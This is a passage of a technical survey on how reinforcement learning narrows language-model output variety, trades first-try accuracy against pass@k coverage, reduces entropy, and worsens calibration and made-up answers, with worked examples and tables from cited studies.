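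Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from paid volunteers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that make this comparison may be reproducing a human habit.

*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't show that RL caused the similarity either. Jiang and colleagues leave open several possible causes, including overlapping pretraining data, alignment and training on other models' output. The Olmo results make the last of these plausible, since the largest single loss of variety in that study coincided with imitating two teacher models.

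### What the remedies cost in quality

A simple way to increase variety is to reward it. Diversity-aware preference training favours good answers that differ from the rest, and curiosity rewards give a bonus for answers the model has rarely tried. But the bonus can outweigh quality. If the novelty bonus is 0.2, an unusual answer that scores 0.85 for quality gets a total of 1.05 and beats a familiar one that scores 1.0.

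GX-Chen and colleagues limit this risk by changing the rewards only of answers above a quality threshold. Their method, MARA, picks the likeliest good answer z in a batch and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

For the two correct answers whose probabilities started at 15 to 1, with β = 0.02, the rarer one receives an extra reward of 0.054, which makes both equally probable at the optimum.

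They used MARA, which they built on the RLOO algorithm, to train Qwen3 1.7B on everyday chat requests. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, much as GRPO does. The "forward" version of MARA averages the KL penalty over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's.

| Training | Reward from a separate reward model | Distinct answers | Embedding variety |
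|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA did not measurably reduce quality, as scored by a reward model. Its effect on variety is less certain. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the forward version's gain in distinct answers stands out from the noise, and neither version restored the embedding variety that RL had removed. A threshold also treats all answers above it as equally good, so setting it too low would promote mediocre ones.

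Sinha, Elango and Liu divide each outcome's reward by how often it appears in the batch. If six of eight correct answers use a river and two use a thief, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each river answer and 4 for each thief answer. In their idealised model, probabilities settle in proportion to rewards, so rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 lead to a split of about 53 to 47. On a small grid with several equally good destinations, GRPO converged on one, while the corrected version found them all. But an answer worth half as much as the best would also appear half as often, which is too often for most purposes. The method also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same, which is much harder to define for essays than for squares on a grid.

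On questions of value, the developer may prefer to set the mix of views directly. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty when the views a model expresses depart from a chosen distribution. At the optimum, the new mix lies between the RLHF result and the target. If a model trained with RLHF alone would express one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split, a penalty that weights the two equally gives about 91%. The formula leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each view unchanged, so it doesn't reduce quality within a view. In two preliminary tests, the method moved one cultural dimension closer to its target while the reward still shifted another. Someone still has to choose the target, because the method doesn't determine it.

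Changing the prompt requires no training. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery had the largest effect. A measure of variety within each model's answers, which uses embeddings to estimate how many directions the answers spread in, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings. Those answers may have been more original or just less clear, and the researchers didn't measure quality.

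Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix diversity loss at inference time alone, but the only inference-time change they tested was suppressing reasoning. The rewordings show that a prompt can bring out at least some of the variety missing from the model's usual answer.

A prompt can also ask for several answers at once, with a probability for each. The user or a program then picks one, and can deliberately choose an unlikely one. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, models sometimes listed several answers without being asked to, though without probabilities. Of 750 answers to the ordinary request for a metaphor about time, 132 were lists of this kind. Of the 37 comparisons that appeared anywhere, 26 appeared only in these lists. Leaving the lists out reduced the effective number of comparisons from 6.2 to 1.9. Most of the lists came from five of the 15 models, so the added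 variety may partly reflect which models wrote them. An item far down a list may be there because it is original, or because the better ones had already been listed.

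## First-try accuracy against the range of problems solved

Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, as well as in stories. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first try. But the model may almost never solve some problems that it used to solve occasionally, so the base model may solve more problems when both get hundreds of tries.

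### Pass@k and its estimator

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of its tries. After RL, the model solves the first on 90% of tries and never solves the second.

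| Attempts k | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

RL has more than quadrupled first-try accuracy, but the base model is more likely to solve a problem at least once when each model gets seven or more attempts. The RL model would be more likely to succeed on every attempt (pass^k), whatever the number of attempts.

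Making exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are all wrong, so the estimate of pass@3 is 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.49, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is unbiased, but when k equals n it can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve may depend on single correct answers.

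### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with the models they started from. For mathematics, the starting models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For code, they were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. For visual reasoning, the starting model was Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

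The RL models led at k = 1 (one attempt per problem) in all three fields, but the starting models overtook them as k increased. The largest k tested was usually between 128 and 1,024. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two RL models known for high scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased.

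The team also trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. These are the results in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 |

Most of the gain in first-try accuracy on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the drop in the range of problems solved came later. By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer test problems than it had at the start, given 256 attempts at each. But this loss is not inevitable. In a comparison of six algorithms, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on the same problems with 256 attempts, about level with the base model.

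Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at selecting among solutions its base model could already produce, but adds no new ones. On AIME 2024, one RL model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 its base model solved. On two sampled problems, the RL model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own likelier solutions. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek R1 outperformed its base model at every k.

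If the base model solves a problem at k = 1,024, that is good evidence that RL did not have to create the ability. RL may still have taught the model something even if the total number of problems solved falls, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. In a sample of coding problems, the RL model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved. A model that fails at large k may also still have the ability, but with a success rate that has fallen, for example, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

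### Lucky guesses

A high pass@1024 on AIME could reflect guesses, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. (This is a different team from the one that studied misled evaluators.) They compared Qwen2.5 32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

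They also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning reaches it 10% of the time, and 30% of attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.34. On average, sound attempts earn 0.56 more than this and flawed ones 0.24 less, so training favours sound reasoning. The argument depends on the model already reasoning soundly some of the time, which fits the view that RL selects among existing abilities. Selection is slow. Late in training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

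The stricter measure relies on an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran this judge several times on each solution and checked some verdicts by hand, but the judge could still favour the style of RL-trained models. RL's advantage was small on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

Guessing can't explain all the crossings, because the curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues also read the successful solutions to school mathematics problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model.

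### Longer and more varied training

Another reply is that the RL runs in these comparisons were too short and too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged RL, extends GRPO with changes meant to keep the model exploring. It periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point. It also chooses training questions dynamically.

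Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models with their starting model in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first-try accuracy was 96%, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

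Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model had missed, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The first version, which had less training, gained 36 and lost 163, so the extra training added 12 to each count. All eight RL models in the comparison lost more questions than they gained, although the losses were small for the two 14-billion-parameter models.

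Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a 1-in-8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts, so two runs of the same model would give different results on that question nearly half the time. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain a split of 175 to 48. ProRL's lasting lead on some puzzles still suggests that RL can extend the range of problems a model solves in practice, mostly outside mathematics.

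Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on one set of problems with either SFT or DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% of problems on the first try and SFT solved 36.0%, but within 256 attempts SFT solved 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%. SFT had worked solutions to imitate, whereas DAPO, an RL method, had to find its own.

### Problems the base model never solves

To test for new ability, researchers can train or test a model on problems its base model has never solved. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected school-level competition problems that small open base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, then gave models trained from them the same number of attempts.

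| Trained model | Method | Previously unsolved problems now solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | RL | 5% |
| ProRL 1.5B, first version | RL | 8% |
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | RL | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | RL with entropy control | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | distillation | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | distillation | 66% |

The lower RL figures are weak evidence of new ability, because the base model could fail a problem 1,024 times in a row and still have a success rate as high as 0.3%. With another 1,024 attempts, it would probably solve some of these problems too. The comparison with distillation is also imperfect, because the starting models and training data differ.

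*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides stronger evidence that RL can teach a model a new procedure. It uses invented families of coding problems that the starting models failed even with many attempts. During RL, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. Neither guessing nor a rare success by the starting model could explain accuracy that high. However, because the problems are synthetic, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training teaches new procedures.

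A model trained with standard GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts at it fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked around this in three rounds of training. In each round, they used 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or not solve at all, trained it with SFT on teacher-written solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because the models also trained on a teacher's solutions, the gain can't be credited to RL alone.

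### Entropy collapse

RLVR also tends to make a model more certain about each next token. Researchers usually measure this with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a 99:1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Researchers use the term "entropy collapse" for a severe fall in entropy during training.

Training reinforces the most likely correct solution most, which makes it even more likely and further reduces the variety of the model's solutions. Eventually, most attempts at a question are so similar that they earn the same reward, leaving GRPO few differences in reward to learn from.

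Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explains the narrowing. On one set of competition problems, the RL model's entropy was 0.22 and the base model's was about 0.47. They raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly but left it behind the base model, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. Token entropy can also be a misleading measure of how varied a model's answers are, because a model can vary its working and still arrive at the same answer. Wu and colleagues found RL models whose token choices had become less certain on average while their final answers had become more concentrated.

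### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the narrowing to continued training on problems the model can already solve. (They are not the team behind *Retaining by Doing*.) A small increase in p raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times that increase. At k = 256, the multiplier is 198 when p is 0.001 and less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. RLVR commonly samples eight attempts per problem, so even one success suggests that pass@256 is already close to 1. Further training on that problem can hardly widen the range of problems solved, but it still concentrates probability on the model's favourite solutions.

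The calculation treats the observed success rate as the true one. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem has a 4% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. So pass@256 can still improve on some problems that look solved.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. The share of problems it solved on at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, mostly early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number that had been solvable.

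In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. Unlike standard GRPO, their method gives every wrong attempt a reward of −1, even when all eight are wrong. This makes those attempts less likely and leaves more probability for others, including any rare correct ones. The result supports the overtraining account, but it could reflect better access to rare solutions as well as new ability.

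Some of the first-try gain in RLVR may come from formatting alone. The base model scored higher on every benchmark when a correct answer counted in any box in the response, instead of only in one particular place.

### What the remedies recover

**Entropy control** is meant to keep unlikely tokens available. With ordinary clipping at 20%, an update gains nothing by raising a token's probability more than that, so the gain stops at 0.012 for a token that starts at 0.01 and at 0.6 for one that starts at 0.5. DAPO sets a looser limit on increases than on decreases to reduce entropy collapse, according to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026). This did not preserve the range of problems solved in the six-algorithm comparison by Yue and colleagues, where DAPO had the lowest pass@256 on the held-out problems, at 67.0%.

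Skywork-OR1, which adjusts its entropy during training and samples at a higher temperature, did best of the RL models on *MATH-Beyond*, but it started from a larger model than the others. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, it gained 26 questions and lost 86.

Using a divergence other than ordinary KL changes what the penalty discourages. Suppose the reference model uses two correct solutions equally often and the policy abandons one. The ordinary KL divergence is then only 0.69, but forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers, grows without limit as the abandoned solution's probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues list such penalties among existing remedies but did not test them, so their effect on pass@k here is unknown. When Yue and colleagues added a weak ordinary KL penalty, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower.

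**Rewards for pass@k** give credit when any of k attempts at a problem succeeds. In effect, they multiply each problem's update by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the model's success rate on that problem. At k = 8, a problem with a 1% success rate gets about 120 times the weight of one with a 50% rate. But if every attempt fails, there is no correct solution to reinforce, even when the weight is large.

Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which estimates this weight from the number of successes in eight attempts and skips problems where it is negligible. They added BBG to an existing form of RL in which correct attempts count less than wrong ones, and compared it with two simpler changes. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

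| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| RL, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| RL, stopped after 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| RL, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
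| RL with BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG prevented the loss at k = 256 on all four benchmarks but lowered first-try accuracy by 1 to 2 points on three of them. It hardly raised pass@256 above the base model's except on AIME 2025, where the 10-point gain amounts to three problems. Stopping training early prevented much of the loss and needed less computation. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset, and none of the studies of narrowing covered here tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

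### When the loss matters

For a user who reads only one answer, higher first-try accuracy (pass@1) matters more than whether the base model could solve more problems given 200 attempts.

In search, a rare success is enough, because a coding system can write hundreds of programs and keep one that passes the tests. This works only if the system has a way to check answers. Without one, it might choose the most common answer and discard a correct solution that appears once in 256 attempts. Even with a checker, the RL model is the better choice if the system can make fewer attempts than the number at which the curves cross.

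Further RL also depends on occasional successes. In the two-problem example, the base model has a 57% chance of solving the second problem at least once in eight attempts, which would give GRPO a correct solution to reinforce. After RL that chance is zero, so the model would learn nothing from another round of GRPO on that problem.

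## Overconfidence and made-up answers

A user who reads only one answer needs to know how far to trust it. A model can help by stating its confidence or by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. RL often makes models less reliable at both, mainly because they usually earn no reward for admitting doubt.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers can measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to an answer, the percentage it states in its response, or how often it repeats the answer when asked again. The same model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another.

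Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
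| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.185.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model is right 65% of the time, so it could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer 65% confidence, but users then couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

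### From base model to assistant

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the best-known example of lost calibration. OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with how often that option was right. The two matched closely in the base model but much less closely after post-training, even though GPT-4's average exam score had barely changed. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT.

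The training objectives may explain this. In pretraining, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If one of two possible continuations follows 60% of the time, the average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.6. Raising the probability to 0.9 increases the average loss to 0.98, so pretraining penalizes overconfidence.

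RL has no such penalty for overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses one of two options 60% of the time on a group of similar questions, and that option is right 60% of the time. The option earns an average reward of 0.6, and the other earns 0.4. By the formula for the optimal policy, RL with β = 0.1 raises the probability of the favoured option from 60% to 92%. The model earns more reward, but the favoured option is still right only 60% of the time.

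*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base, SFT and DPO versions of one Mistral 7B model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation, since SFT keeps the pretraining loss and DPO replaces it. The paper also reports that reasoning step by step can worsen a model's calibration.

Later models can be badly calibrated too. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5 mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.62 on one emotion-rating task and 0.33 on a humour task. Those tasks are narrow and subjective, so the results are weak evidence about calibration on factual questions. Without the base versions of these models, outsiders can't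 tell how much of the error came from post-training.

Developers can correct the confidence figures without retraining the model. Temperature scaling raises the odds of each answer to the power 1/T, so at T = 2 a confidence of 92% becomes 77%. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a DPO-trained Llama model from 0.195 to 0.113. Further training designed to improve calibration reduced it to 0.024. But training on calibration error alone made the model drift towards random guessing, with a calibration error near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

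Temperature scaling normally requires a set of questions with known answers. The method tested on GPT-4o used a small base model instead and cut the ECE to 7.0%. These corrections change only the confidence score attached to an answer, so a chatbot that doesn't show the score will still present a wrong answer as fact.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

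Such errors begin in pretraining, before RL. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will make some things up even if its pretraining data contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Calibration doesn't prevent these errors, because a model that assigns equal probability to all 365 dates is perfectly calibrated and will nearly always name the wrong one.

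Post-training removes some falsehoods. RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. But Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess confidently after post-training because most tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

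RLVR usually gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and anything else 0, including "I don't know". Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a hard question: one correct guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8, so the correct guess scores above average, and "I don't know" scores as far below average as the wrong guesses. If every guess is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the question provides no training signal. Training can therefore make abstaining less likely but can never directly make it more likely.

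Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The last column below gives the expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% |
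|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The instructions have to state the threshold because a model that often abstains and one that often guesses would each do better under different hidden penalties. If the threshold is stated, one model can adapt to all of them. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers will keep rewarding guesses if only a few specialist tests penalize them.

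### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested whether RL makes models less likely to respond that a question has no answer. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make competition problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact or making it ambiguous.

In one of the original problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version doesn't say where the list starts, so the erased number could also be 37, if the list runs from 27 to 44. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

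The researchers used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. The models rarely refused unanswerable questions even before RL, and after ordinary RL on solvable problems, all four refused them less often. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

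They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the answer "I don't know" on those. The table compares models trained with ordinary RL to models trained on this mixture.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
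| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The mixture restored refusals in three of the models, but scores fell by 2 to 5 points on school mathematics and 3 to 8 on the AMC competition. The smallest model needed at least 30% unanswerable problems in the mixture to learn to refuse. When half the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Faulty training problems may explain part of the loss. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and found that about 13% were not proper unanswerable problems.

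Refusals also rose on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions, reaching 99% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable test questions were in mathematics, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well.

The reward also leaves some incentive to guess, because "I don't know" earns 0 on a solvable problem, the same as a wrong answer. The models learned to spot problems with missing information, but were not rewarded for saying that a solvable problem was too hard for them.

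### Made-up answers in o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, or safety report, comparing its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with an earlier one, o1, on short factual questions (SimpleQA) and questions about people (PersonQA). The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming they are percentages of all questions, as their totals suggest. The final column deducts a point for each made-up answer, as the threshold rule does at t = 0.5.

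| Test | Model | Correct | Made up | Neither | Correct minus made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 31 |
| | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 26 |
| | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | −12 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 3 |
| | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | −2 |
| | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | −59 |

On PersonQA, o3's rate of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its rate of made-up answers was 17 percentage points higher. o3 scores higher on both tests if only correct answers count, but o1 scores higher if each error loses a point.

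OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said the cause needed more research. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. The results fit the theory that RL encourages guessing, but they don't test it, because OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale RL and the models differ in other ways. The figures for o1 come from the version in use at the time, not the one OpenAI launched. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from production.

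### When repeated answers all agree

A common way to detect made-up answers is to ask the same question several times. If a model gives a different date each time it is asked for a person's birthday, it is probably guessing. Researchers group the answers by meaning and treat high entropy across the groups as a warning.

The method fails if training has made a model repeat one answer, right or wrong. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into a single cluster on 40% of the questions when answers were grouped by shared word pairs, and on 79% when they were grouped by embedding similarity. Cluster entropy on those questions is zero whether the answer is true or false, so its AUROC there is 0.5 by definition.

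On a sample of 200 TruthfulQA questions, entropy-based detectors scored between 0.501 and 0.512, so disagreement between a model's answers was almost useless as a warning that they were wrong. TruthfulQA may be an unusually hard case, because a model could consistently repeat a common misconception even without RL.

The effect varied greatly between models, as these rates of single-cluster questions show.

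| Model | Single-cluster questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, assistant | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, assistant | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 1.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT | 1.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3, after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% |

Liu blames DPO rather than SFT, based on the Zephyr models, but the change there is only 2.5 percentage points. Tülu 3 went through both DPO and RLVR and had the lowest rate in the table, so neither method always causes the problem. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and other teams would need to replicate it before developers could rely on the 40% figure.

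When the answers agree, the probabilities of individual tokens can still help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 where Liu's word-pair method found a single cluster, and a higher AUROC of 0.724 on school mathematics. Answering only the half of the mathematics questions with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

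Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, after each answer and changed the reward to

c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

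Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would score −0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Adding the point for correctness raises the first score to 0.25 on average and leaves the second at 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They then tested the model on six other datasets and measured its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

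| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL with confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on the training task, HotpotQA, but increased it on other tasks. The base model's stated confidence was already too high, and RL narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA by making more answers correct. The ordinary RL model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1 on both sets of tests, as they would if it claimed 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

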